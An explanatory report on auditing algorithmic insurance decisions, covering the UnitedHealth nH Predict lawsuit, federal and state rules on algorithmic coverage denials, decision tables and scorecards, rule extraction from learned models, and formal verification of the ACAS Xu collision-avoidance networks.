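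UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first round of evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025. In March 2026 she decided which documents the company had to hand over, in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026):

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
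|---|---|---|
| The tool | how it works, its goals and expected benefits, who developed it, and whether they meant it to replace doctors' decisions | its data, rules, source code and medical guidelines |
| Money | expected savings on post-acute claims | overall revenue and profits |
| Staff | evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | disciplinary records of other naviHealth employees |
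| Oversight | its AI review board's records on nH Predict, and government investigations of its use | internal investigations into other algorithms |

Elkins found that the source code and data were not relevant to the contract claims. This is reasonable, since the plan documents promised that certain people would decide and did not promise that any software would be accurate. But it means the patients may prove what UnitedHealth wanted the tool to do without being able to run it on a single case. The court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose the design documents but not the code, so ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary, is only partly right here when it suggests that courts may order insurers to disclose the "inner workings" of such tools.

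Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to 2017, so that the patients can compare its practices before and after it adopted the tool. She cited a US Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This finding is a good reason to look further, but it can't show that the estimates caused the increase. naviHealth's staff took over the reviews the same month UnitedHealth started using the tool, and stricter reviewers could have raised the denial rate even without the tool.

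UnitedHealth got an extra month, until April 29, to produce the documents. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) then gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent a wider class, and set a trial-ready date of December 6, 2027.

Those dates may have changed. On September 1, Elkins extended the deadline for the patients' experts to October 14 and told both sides to propose changes to the rest of the schedule, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). She also let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would undo a price approved by a regulator. The patients want part of their premiums back because they say plans that used nH Predict in this way were worth less than they paid.

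UnitedHealth filed its new answer three days later. The court had still not decided whether the company used nH Predict to deny care. Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a similar case in Kentucky. The *Scheduling Order* (2025) in that case gives the patients until December 22, 2026 to file their last arguments on whether they can represent a class.

### A 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

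The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", based on a further allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by federal administrative judges. But only appealed denials can be reversed, and most patients don't appeal.

Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, gives figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers. In 2023 they denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorization. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals.

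Suppose that an insurer denies 1,000 claims, patients appeal 120 of them, and 108 of the appeals succeed. The reversal rate is 108 out of 120, or 90%. If every reversal corrected a real mistake and the other 12 denials were right, the error rate among all 1,000 denials depends on the 880 that nobody appealed:

| Share of the 880 that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Error rate among all denials |
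|---|---|---|
| none | 108 | 10.8% |
| 30% | 372 | 37.2% |
| 90% | 900 | 90% |
| all | 988 | 98.8% |

The error rate is 90% only if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. That seems unlikely, because patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But some of these patients are too ill to appeal or have nobody to help them, so the lowest figure isn't safe to assume either.

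The range is even wider if, as the complaint alleges, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, the same figure that Cigna's patients cite. In that case, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the error rate could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. The 0.2% figure probably doesn't apply here, because it comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, whose members are mostly under 65.

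A reversal does not always mean the denial was wrong. The patient's doctor may have sent new records, or the patient may have got worse. If UnitedHealth pays claims late in the appeals process to keep them out of court, as the patients allege, those reversals are not evidence of whether the original denials were right.

To measure nH Predict's accuracy, an auditor would compare its predictions with how long patients turned out to need care, including patients who were never denied. Even a perfect count of wrong denials would not give the tool's error rate, because the tool also makes estimates for patients whose care UnitedHealth approves, and a medical director can wrongly deny care after an accurate estimate.

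### Federal rules for Medicare Advantage

Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient there. A patient who needs therapy only twice a week, or who could get it at home, does not qualify. Medicare also limits coverage to 100 days in each benefit period, and none of these rules depends on how long similar patients stayed.

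A CMS rule published in April 2023 requires Medicare Advantage plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. When a plan decides whether care is medically necessary, it must consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review any denial for lack of medical necessity. These requirements applied to coverage from January 2024, after UnitedHealth had stopped paying for Lokken's and Tetzloff's care.

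In a set of answers for insurers in February 2024, CMS explained how the rule applies to algorithms. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end post-acute care based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that the patient no longer meets the criteria. CMS added that using an algorithm breaks the rule if coverage decisions are based on a large dataset instead of the individual patient's circumstances.

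UnitedHealth's description of its process fits this guidance. Under the guidance, UnitedHealth can use nH Predict to choose a review date, but it can't treat the predicted date as the end of coverage.

### State laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers algorithms and "other software tools" as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its software is too simple to be AI. The software must not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make that decision, as under the state rule that Cigna's patients cite. The software must also use the patient's own clinical history and not rely solely on data about a group. State regulators may inspect it.

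Other states have since passed their own versions:

| State and law | In force from | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | an automated system may not make a denial, wholly or partly |
| Maryland, HB 820 | October 2025 | software may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial on grounds of medical necessity |
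| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | a medical director must review each such denial and use independent judgment |

The difference between "sole basis" and "wholly or partly" affects which rows a decision table can contain. Suppose a row ends coverage if the predicted date has passed and the patient can walk 50 metres. This row would clearly break the Texas "wholly or partly" rule, but under a "sole basis" rule the insurer could argue that the denial also rests on the patient's ability to walk. A "sole basis" rule is therefore easy to satisfy on paper by adding a second condition, even one that most patients meet.

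These state laws probably don't protect people in Lokken's position. Under the Medicare Act, federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans "supersede any State law or regulation", except state laws on licensing and solvency. Bloomberg Government notes that ERISA often overrides state laws for employers' plans too. An auditor should therefore find out what kind of plan a patient has before choosing which rule to test.

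### The prediction as a prompt for review

CMS's guidance on predictions can be written as a decision table. This one covers the first 100 days of a stay and has three inputs: whether the predicted end date has passed (*e*), the coordinator's current assessment (*c*) and the physician's current finding (*m*).

| Row | Predicted date passed (*e*) | Coordinator's assessment (*c*) | Physician's finding (*m*) | Outcome |
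|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | none yet | none yet | continue |
| 2 | yes | none yet | none yet | continue and start a review |
| 3 | - | criteria met | none yet | continue |
| 4 | - | doubtful | none yet | continue and refer to a physician |
| 5 | - | - | criteria met | continue |
| 6 | - | - | criteria not met | end coverage after notice |

The inputs allow 18 combinations. Rows 1 and 2 cover one each, rows 3 and 4 cover two each, and rows 5 and 6 cover six each, so every combination matches exactly one row.

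Write *D*(*e*, *c*, *m*) for the outcome. The hard constraint is:

for every *e*, *c* and *m*: if *D*(*e*, *c*, *m*) = end coverage, then *m* = criteria not met.

The constraint holds because only row 6 ends coverage, and row 6 requires that finding. The prediction affects only rows 1 and 2, and coverage continues in both. An auditor can therefore treat the prediction as a free variable, like the fraud score, and doesn't need the source code that Elkins let UnitedHealth withhold.

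The system has to clear the old assessment and finding whenever a new review begins or a patient wins an appeal. Otherwise, the physician's earlier finding would still be on file after an appeal like the one Tetzloff's wife won, and row 6 would end coverage again the next day without anyone looking at the patient.

The table also doesn't limit how often UnitedHealth can review a patient. Suppose physicians mistakenly end coverage in 5% of reviews of patients who still need care, and the mistakes are independent. Such a patient has about a 10% chance of wrongly losing coverage after two reviews and about a 26% chance after six. If a short prediction leads to earlier and more frequent reviews, it raises the patient's risk even though it never ends coverage by itself. UnitedHealth could remove this effect by reviewing everyone on the same schedule, but it would then spend time reviewing patients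 who obviously need to stay.

### Was the care medically necessary?

The physician's finding is an input to the table, so if a physician wrongly enters "criteria not met", row 6 ends coverage as designed. Checking the finding means deciding whether this patient needed skilled care every day and whether they could "as a practical matter" have received it elsewhere. The answer may depend on whether someone at home can lift the patient, or whether a therapist will travel to their town.

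Doctors can disagree in good faith about how long a patient needs care. Lokken's doctor was "dumbfounded" that UnitedHealth had ended his coverage, but the people who heard his appeals sided with the company.

The lawsuit may not settle this either. Tunheim limited the case to whether UnitedHealth kept the promises in its plan documents, and Elkins refused the patients' request for documents about whether nH Predict met generally accepted standards of medical practice. To settle it, other doctors would have to re-examine a random sample, as with Cigna's denials.

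### Did staff feel pressed to follow the prediction?

In row 4 of the table, a coordinator who fears missing a target could enter "doubtful" for a patient they would otherwise have approved, which would send the case to a physician. A log of the reviews would look normal, as it could with Cigna's bulk signatures.

The staff evaluations and disciplinary records that Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce are better evidence. They could show whether the 1% target existed, whom it applied to and what happened to people who missed it. Elkins also ordered the company to name the coordinators and medical directors who worked on the cases of 300 patients, so the patients' lawyers can ask some of them directly.

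An auditor could also compare the date each patient's coverage ended with the predicted date. If coverage ended on the predicted date for most patients, staff may have been following the prediction, or the prediction may have been accurate. To tell these apart, the insurer could hide the prediction from staff in a random half of cases. If coverage ended close to the predicted date much more often when staff could see the prediction, it was influencing them.

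UnitedHealth may already have similar data, because it says that coordinators have not used nH Predict in prior authorization since May 2023. An auditor could compare denial rates before and after that change. The comparison should stop at the end of 2023, because CMS's new rule took effect in January 2024 and could also have changed the denial rate.

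## How much of a learned insurance score fits in a table

An auditor who treats a score as a free variable can prove that it never causes a forbidden denial, but can't find out which customers get high scores. If the insurer could write the model as a table, the auditor could read that table too. How well this works depends on how many inputs the model uses, how they combine, and how closely the table has to match the model.

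### Copying an insurer's premium rules

Two studies did the reverse and trained models to copy an insurer's DMN logic. Because that logic gives the right answer for every case, the researchers could measure exactly how accurate each copy was.

Dinev (2022), in *Combining Decision Modeling and Machine Learning*, a thesis at TU Wien, used a DMN model that a car insurer was running to calculate premiums. Three small decisions produced factors, and a fourth combined them in a linear formula. Dinev queried the model with 12,000 combinations of its six inputs and recorded the premiums, which ranged from 900 to 49,000. Several kinds of model then trained on 80% of these cases and predicted the rest:

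| Model | Mean error | Mean error as a share of the premium | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 781 | 6.7% | 1,129 |
| Single regression tree | 3,568 | 25% | 4,401 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 3.3 | 0.03% | 4.3 |

Of these models, only the single tree converts directly into a reasonably short decision table, and it did worst. Each row can return only one fixed premium, so the table approximates a sloping line with a few steps. The insurer avoids this by using small decisions only for the factors and calculating the final sum with a formula.

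Dinev concluded that XGBoost could replace a decision table. This would make an auditor's job harder, because the original rules are exact and, as Dinev acknowledges, far simpler. XGBoost did worse on a larger set of 12 million cases, with a root mean square error of 111. Dinev attributes this to overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training data, but a thousand times more data usually makes overfitting less likely. The larger set may have contained combinations that the smaller one lacked.

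In 2023 researchers repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with ten DMN models, containing 57 tables, from an international insurance company. They generated 100,000 random cases per model and counted a prediction as correct if it came within 1% of the insurer's result. The trained models were right more than 95% of the time on average. Boosted trees again did best almost every time, and single trees struggled with the more complicated rules. A copy this close may be good enough for estimating prices, but a hard constraint has to hold in every case.

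The project also estimated how much each input mattered and coloured the DMN diagram to match. Two professional modellers who tried this liked it, and their feedback suggested questioning, and perhaps removing, inputs with a weight below 1%. Removing them could simplify a table, but it is risky where a policy has rare exceptions. An exclusion for injuries by one breed of dog affects very few claims, so its input would get a weight near zero, but removing that input would change what the policy covers.

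Both studies used prices generated by rules, with no random variation. A fraud model learns from real claims, where similar customers can have different outcomes, and nobody knows of a short set of rules that reproduces its output.

### Why tables grow

Suppose a fraud model has ten inputs and the insurer divides each into five bands. A table with one row for every combination needs 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 rows, and an eleventh input would raise this to almost 49 million. Software could process a table that large, since Medicare's table of code pairs for practitioners already has 2.6 million rows. But while an auditor can understand each Medicare row by itself, they would have to compare thousands of neighbouring rows in the fraud table to see how the inputs affect anyone's score.

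Dashes can merge many rows if a few inputs settle the outcome. They help much less when the inputs trade off against each other. For example, let *x* measure how new a policy is and *y* how large the claim is, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the model refers a claim when *x* + *y* is at least 1. On a graph, the boundary between "pay" and "refer" is a diagonal line. The rows of a table are rectangles, so they can only follow the line in steps:

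1. Cut the square into *n* vertical strips, each 1/*n* wide. In each strip, the table pays claims below one fixed value of *y* and refers the rest.
2. The diagonal falls by 1/*n* across a strip. The best place for the step is halfway down, which leaves two small triangles where the table and the model disagree.
3. Each triangle is 1/(2*n*) wide and 1/(2*n*) high, so its area is 1/(8*n*²). The two together cover 1/(4*n*²).
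4. Over all *n* strips, the error is *n* × 1/(4*n*²) = 1/(4*n*).

For an error of 1%, the table needs 25 strips, or 50 rows if each strip has one row for "pay" and one for "refer". For an error of 0.1%, it needs 250 strips.

That is still manageable, but the number grows very quickly with more inputs. Suppose the model adds up ten inputs and refers a claim when the total is at least 5. The table needs a step in the tenth input for each combination of bands in the other nine. With the same band width of 1/25, there are 25⁹ combinations, or about 3.8 trillion. In many of them the first nine inputs already determine the outcome, but well over a trillion still need their own step, even though the same rule can be written as a one-line formula.

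### Scorecards

An additive scorecard gives points for each input separately and adds them up. With ten inputs of five bands each, it needs only 10 × 5 = 50 entries and a threshold. In DMN, a 50-row table with the Collect policy can add the points, because each claim matches one row per input. A second table then compares the total with the threshold.

A smaller scorecard for claims up to 1,000 euros might look like this, with a referral at 6 points or more:

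| Input | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of policy | over a year: 0 | 1 to 12 months: 1 | under a month: 3 |
| Claims in the past two years | none: 0 | one: 1 | two or more: 3 |
| Amount (euros) | up to 300: 0 | above 300, up to 700: 1 | above 700: 2 |

A customer with a three-week-old policy and one earlier claim who asks for 900 euros gets 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 points, so the claim goes to an employee.

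An auditor can prove things about this score that they could not prove if it were a free variable. For example, a claim on a policy more than a year old can get at most 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 points, so the scorecard never refers a small claim on such a policy.

Some learned models work in the same way. Logistic regression, a common method for estimating probabilities, adds up a contribution from each input to get a total *t*, and then turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

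*s* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The score reaches 0.8 exactly when *t* reaches ln 4, or about 1.39, so the auditor can work with the total and ignore the logistic curve. Generalized additive models are more flexible, because an input's contribution can rise and fall along a curve. The insurer can draw each curve or cut it into bands. If it gives the auditor the bands, it should also use them to score claims, because the original curves will give slightly different scores.

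The saving shrinks when inputs interact. Perhaps a large claim is suspicious only in the first month of a policy. Separate points can't express this, because they add the same amount for a large claim whoever makes it. The insurer needs a joint table for amount and policy age, with 25 entries instead of 10. The totals for ten inputs with five bands grow quickly:

| Joint tables for | Number of tables | Entries |
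|---|---|---|
| each input separately | 10 | 50 |
| every pair of inputs | 45 | 1,125 |
| every group of three | 120 | 15,000 |
| every group of four | 210 | 131,250 |
| all ten inputs together | 1 | 9,765,625 |

Few models need a joint table for every pair of inputs. A score with ten separate tables and ten joint tables for pairs has 300 entries, which an auditor could read in an afternoon. Joint tables do make proofs harder, though. Adding up the highest entry from each table still gives a safe upper limit, but when two tables share an input, their highest entries may occur at different values of that input. No real claim could then reach the limit, and the auditor might get a false alarm.

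### Photographs and free text

A scorecard also needs inputs that are meaningful as separate columns. A 12-megapixel photograph of a dented car contains 36 million colour values. A table could have a column for each one, but a single value means nothing on its own, and moving the camera slightly changes most of them while the dent stays the same. Free text has a similar problem, because "Someone took my phone on the tram" and "pickpocketed, line 4, Tuesday" may describe the same theft but have no words in common.

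An insurer can use a separate model to turn a photograph into a yes-or-no column such as "damage visible", which a table can test easily. But the decision still depends on a learned model, only at an earlier step. The auditor then has to either assume that the model could give either answer for any photograph, or measure how often it is wrong on photographs that people have checked.

### Extracting rules from a trained model

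Any model built from ordinary decision trees can be written as an exact table. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that software can convert a boosted-tree model or a random forest into one tree that behaves identically. A random forest combines many trees by averaging their predictions or taking a vote.

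A single tree that exactly reproduces an ensemble can be very large. If a score adds up 20 tiny trees, each with one yes-or-no question about a different input, and every combination of answers gives a different total, an exact table needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows. Checking whether a smaller tree matches an ensemble on every input is also NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases.

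Most methods therefore use a surrogate, a simple model that approximates a complicated one. In an example from *ReasonX* (2026), a surrogate tree agreed with an XGBoost model on 92.1% of cases that were not in its training data. A deeper tree would agree more often but produce more complicated rules, a trade-off that *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes for surrogates in general.

Even if an auditor proves that the surrogate satisfies a constraint, the model may still violate it where the two disagree. Overall agreement can also be misleading when fraud is rare. If a model flags 1% of claims, a table that flags none agrees with it 99% of the time. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes a better measure for such data, in which agreement is calculated separately for each class. The table that flags nothing would score 0% on the claims the model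 flags.

Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 ways of turning a random forest into something readable, using 11 simulations and 67 benchmark datasets. No method was best at everything, but inTrees did best overall on the benchmarks for predicting categories. It takes rules from the forest and orders them, producing the equivalent of a DMN table with the First policy and a default output.

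For predicting numbers, SLIM came closest to the forest on 23 of 28 benchmarks. It sorts cases with a small tree and applies a different linear formula to each group, so the best readable copy was usually a short table with formulas rather than fixed values in its output column. This fits Dinev's result, where the single tree did badly on premiums that a linear formula had produced.

A surrogate can also match the forest's predictions while relying on different variables. In one simulation, the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two conditions was true. A method called RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best, but the variables in its rules differed a lot from the forest's. Such rules could mislead an auditor who is checking whether the forest uses a forbidden variable.

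Another approach is to pick the most typical tree from the forest itself. In one of the simulations, this tree had 671 splits and was still the worst match for the forest's predictions. Because a single tree may miss patterns in the forest, *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (2026) tests small groups of representative trees, which would give an auditor several tables to combine.

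Mairhöfer and colleagues report their main results as ranks, so even the top-ranked method on a dataset may copy the original model poorly. They also kept most of the trees small by requiring each final group to contain at least 10% of the training cases. A table with that limit can have at most ten rows, and no row could isolate a fraud pattern that occurs in 1% of claims.

### Replacing the model with its copy

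An insurer could discard the original model and decide claims with the extracted table. The auditor's proofs would then apply to the running system, and the only question would be how much less accurate the table was than the model.

The loss can be larger than the agreement suggests. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained three models on a dataset of medical insurance costs. They differ in how much of the variation in real costs they explain:

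| Model | Variation in costs explained |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 87% |
| Linear formula trained on the costs | 78% |
| Linear formula trained to copy the network | 67% |

The copy explained 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, but it predicted real costs less accurately than a formula built without the network. An insurer that wants a readable model should also train one directly on real outcomes and compare the two.

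The size of the gap is odd, though. If all these figures come from the same data, adding a linear correction to the network would remove most of its remaining error. The network may not have been well trained, and a better one might have produced a better copy.

### Auditing a score through queries

An auditor may not have the model if the insurer buys its scores from a company such as Verisk. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested a language model, GPT-6 Astra, as an auditor that could only send inputs to a model and look at the predictions. Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a stroke trial to predict death or disability. They then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age or a risk factor that lowered the predicted risk.

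GPT-6 Astra wrote formulas with a median of 128 terms that explained 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs. An analyst's formula with 42 terms explained 95.9%. Using about three times as many terms reduced the unexplained variation from 4.1% to 2.4%, but few people would find a formula with 128 terms easy to read.

The language model, GPT-6 Astra, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A conventional script found all 24, but Liu and Yang had written it knowing which kinds of flaw to look for. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that the checks did not find in the model at all.

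An auditor could test a fraud score bought from a vendor the same way if the vendor allowed enough queries. The auditor could then easily confirm any flaw by repeating the query that revealed it.

### Should insurers use readable models from the start?

Extraction would be unnecessary if the insurer used a scorecard or an additive model as its fraud score. The auditor could then read exactly what the system runs. Insurers might object that a readable model is less accurate, but this is not always true. Liu and Yang tested their original models on patients who had joined the trial later. They used the C statistic, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who did not:

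| Model | Death or dependency | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Additive model with up to ten pairs of inputs | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Boosted trees | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Neural network | 0.791 | 0.789 |

The two readable models did at least as well as the others. An insurer with similar data would gain nothing from using a neural network, and using one would make the auditor's work much harder.

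Complex models predict better on some other datasets. On Eshbaugh's insurance data, the neural network clearly beat the best linear formula. However, Eshbaugh did not test a readable additive model with curved effects and interactions between a few pairs of inputs, which might have closed much of the gap. The case for complex models is stronger for photographs and free text.

Readable scores may also be easier to cheat. A fraudster who knew the small scorecard above could wait until a policy was more than a year old, and the score would never trigger a referral. CMS kept some of its quantity caps secret for a similar reason. But the insurer can show a scorecard to an auditor in confidence.

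If a fraud score uses only ordinary columns, an auditor could reasonably ask the insurer to train an additive model on the same data and report how much worse it does. The insurer has little reason to keep the opaque model if the difference is small, but can at least cite the figure to justify keeping it if the difference is large.

### Factor tables in US rate filings

US insurance regulators have long read fitted models as tables, because insurers file their pricing rules with the states. A traditional rating plan multiplies a base rate by a factor for each customer characteristic. If the base rate is $600, the territory factor is 1.20 and the driving-record factor is 0.90, the premium is $600 × 1.20 × 0.90 = $648.

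Insurers often estimate these factors with a generalized linear model (GLM). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so such a plan is a scorecard. The insurer can print the factors for each characteristic in a short table, and a regulator can see how living in one territory rather than another changes a customer's premium.

This can expose a bad rule quickly. According to minutes published by NAIC (2025), Pennsylvania refused a plan in which the rate for an "unknown" territory was more than 1,000% higher than the rate for a known one. The state had to raise the issue three times before the insurer removed the factor. The regulator could object to the factor without knowing how the insurer had estimated it.

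A tree ensemble has no single factor for territory, because the effect of territory can depend on every other input. NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022), its guidance on random forests and boosted trees in car and home insurance, instead gives regulators a long list of information they may need. The list has four levels, from what a regulator needs to begin a review to details for cases where serious concerns remain. The basic questions cover the sources of the data, the treatment of missing values, and any other model that supplies an input, such as a credit score.

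A regulator can learn a lot from the answers about how the insurer built the model, but they do not provide a table of factors. According to NAIC, most regulators also "do not plan to rebuild any models".

States can ask NAIC's staff, whose time is limited, for a technical review. In a draft of the review manual, NAIC (2025) limited each state to two new models a month. The draft's checklist of required documents covered only GLMs, with checklists for other models to follow. The task force in charge adopted the manual that autumn, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025).

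Under the *Predictive Modeling Checklist* from Arizona's insurance department (DIFI), an insurer submits its predictive model in a separate filing from the associated rates and rating factors. This resembles DMN's split between a learned function and the table that uses its result. If an insurer sorts an ensemble's output into bands and files a factor for each band, the regulator can see how much a high score costs a customer but not why the customer got that score.

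Rate filings cover premiums, so a regulator would not normally see a claims fraud score in one. An insurer could still prepare the same kind of factor table for its fraud score and keep it for auditors.

### Properties that no row shows

Even if an insurer could fit its whole fraud score into a table, an auditor would still need data to judge it. The scorecard above gives 3 points to policies under a month old, but the table doesn't show whether new customers commit more fraud.

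A score is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. Among claims with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be fraudulent. If only 300 of 1,000 such claims are, the score overstates the risk, although the table works exactly as before. An employee who sees "0.8" next to a claim may be too suspicious of an honest customer.

Insurers can't easily check this for low scores. Under the four-row table, investigators see a small claim only if it scores at least 0.8, and the insurer pays the rest without finding out whether they were honest. To check the low scores, the insurer would have to investigate a random sample of the claims it would otherwise pay without investigation.

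Suppose that 100 of 10,000 small claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 80 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 legitimate claims. Its accuracy is about 94.9%, but only 14% of the claims it flags are fraudulent. A model that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate and catch no fraud. An auditor should therefore ask what share of fraud the model catches and how many honest customers it delays. The insurer needs claims with known outcomes to answer these questions.

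A table can treat ethnic groups very differently without a column for ethnicity, because other columns can act as proxies for it. Suppose a row refers all claims from certain postcodes. If 60% of honest claimants in one ethnic group live there, compared with 20% in another, the row delays honest claimants in the first group three times as often. This can happen in a table written by people as easily as in a learned model. Deleting the postcode column may not solve the problem, because a combination of other inputs may reveal much the same information.

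To measure the gap, an auditor needs information about which group each claimant belongs to. Insurers often don't record this, so analysts may have to estimate it from other data. US regulators have been studying how to do this, and the NAIC's education sessions in early 2025 covered statistical methods for estimating race and ethnicity. Errors in these estimates can hide a real difference or distort its size.

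NAIC's draft manual rules out any separate staff analysis of whether a model's results correlate with unlawful characteristics or have a disparate impact (when an apparently neutral rule harms one group more than others). Staff leave that analysis to others, so their favourable technical review of a pricing model is not evidence that it passes such a test.

Insurers also dispute whether such a test should apply. In *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, NAMIC, a trade association for mutual insurers, objects to a draft NAIC white paper that would apply a proxy and disparate-impact standard to every rating factor. NAMIC argues that this has "no basis in controlling law". An auditor can show statistically that one group waits three times as often as another, but the law determines whether the insurer must change the row.

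## An aircraft collision table replaced by a neural network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its complete decision table was too large for the aircraft's computers, so its engineers trained neural networks to copy the table. Researchers then proved that the networks satisfied certain hard constraints. An insurer could use the same method on a fraud score to answer questions that an auditor can't settle by treating the score as a free variable.

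### Why the table had to shrink

ACAS Xu tells a drone what to do when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. It has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system picks the one with the best score.

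The table covers 120 million points. If a situation falls between points, the system uses the nearest one, so each point works like a DMN row that covers a small box of situations. These rows were calculated with an optimisation method called dynamic programming, not written by hand.

Certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the engineers wanted the system to run on older computers, where anything under about 120 megabytes would fit. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, compared several ways to get there:

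| Version | Storage | Points where the advice differs from the 2 GB table |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | hundreds of gigabytes | not given |
| Table with fewer points | over 2 gigabytes | none |
| Decision trees | up to 100 megabytes | over 6% |
| One neural network | 2.4 megabytes | 2% |

The single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so Julian and colleagues trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one runs at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

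At first the small networks were less safe. In 10 million simulated encounters, they had 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. One reason was a rule in the table that abruptly penalised "clear of conflict" when a drone had already received a turn advisory and the two aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet. Neural networks copy sudden jumps badly. The engineers removed this rule from the training data and applied it to the networks' scores as a separate formula, much as DMN keeps rules outside a learned model. After this and one more change to the training, the rate fell to 1.45, although the networks reversed the direction of a turn more often than the table did.

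### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Simulations can't cover every situation, but the method Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented in *Reluplex* (2017) can. They tested it on an early prototype of the 45 networks.

Each network has 300 hidden units called ReLUs. A ReLU calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and returns that sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise:

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

A unit is therefore either "on" and outputs *z*, or "off" and outputs 0. The formula is linear in both cases, and linear problems are easy for a computer. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

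To check a property, the user specifies a range for each input and an output that must not occur. Reluplex then looks for an input in the range that produces the forbidden output:

1. It writes the network as linear equations, with separate variables for the values before and after each ReLU.
2. It starts from trial values and adjusts any that fall outside their permitted range. At this stage, the values before and after a ReLU may disagree.
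3. It repairs a ReLU whose two values disagree. This may push another value out of range, in which case it returns to step 2.
4. Along the way, it works out tighter limits on the values. If these show that a unit must be on, or must be off, it drops the other case.
5. If the same unit has needed five repairs, it splits the problem into two, one with the unit on and one with it off, and searches both.

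If all the values fit, they are a counterexample to the property. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property holds for every input in the range. In the experiments, often only about 10% of the units had to be split.

### A network with two units

Suppose that an insurer's fraud model looks only at the amount claimed, *x*, in thousands of euros, and has two ReLUs:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − 0.2)

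*h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 0.6)

*s* = 0.3 + *h*₁ − 1.5*h*₂

The auditor wants to know whether a claim of up to 1,000 euros can ever score 0.8 or more, which would send it to an employee. The input range is 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1 and the forbidden output is *s* ≥ 0.8. Two units give four cases:

| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Amounts | Score | Can it reach 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 | no |
| on | off | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.1 + *x* | no, at most 0.7 |
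| on | on | 0.6 to 1 | 1 − 0.5*x* | no, at most 0.7 |
| off | on | none | | no |

The property holds. Tighter limits give the same answer without splitting. A score of 0.8 requires *h*₁ to be at least 0.5, so *x* must be at least 0.7. Both units are then on, and the score is 1 − 0.5*x*, which is at most 0.65, so it cannot reach 0.8.

The proof would also show that the row denying small claims that score at least 0.95 would never apply with this model, so the earlier warning about it was a false alarm.

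### Ten properties of the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and others on only one. In these networks, the lowest score is best.

| Property | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a set limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear" is never the worst advice | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
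| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear" | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
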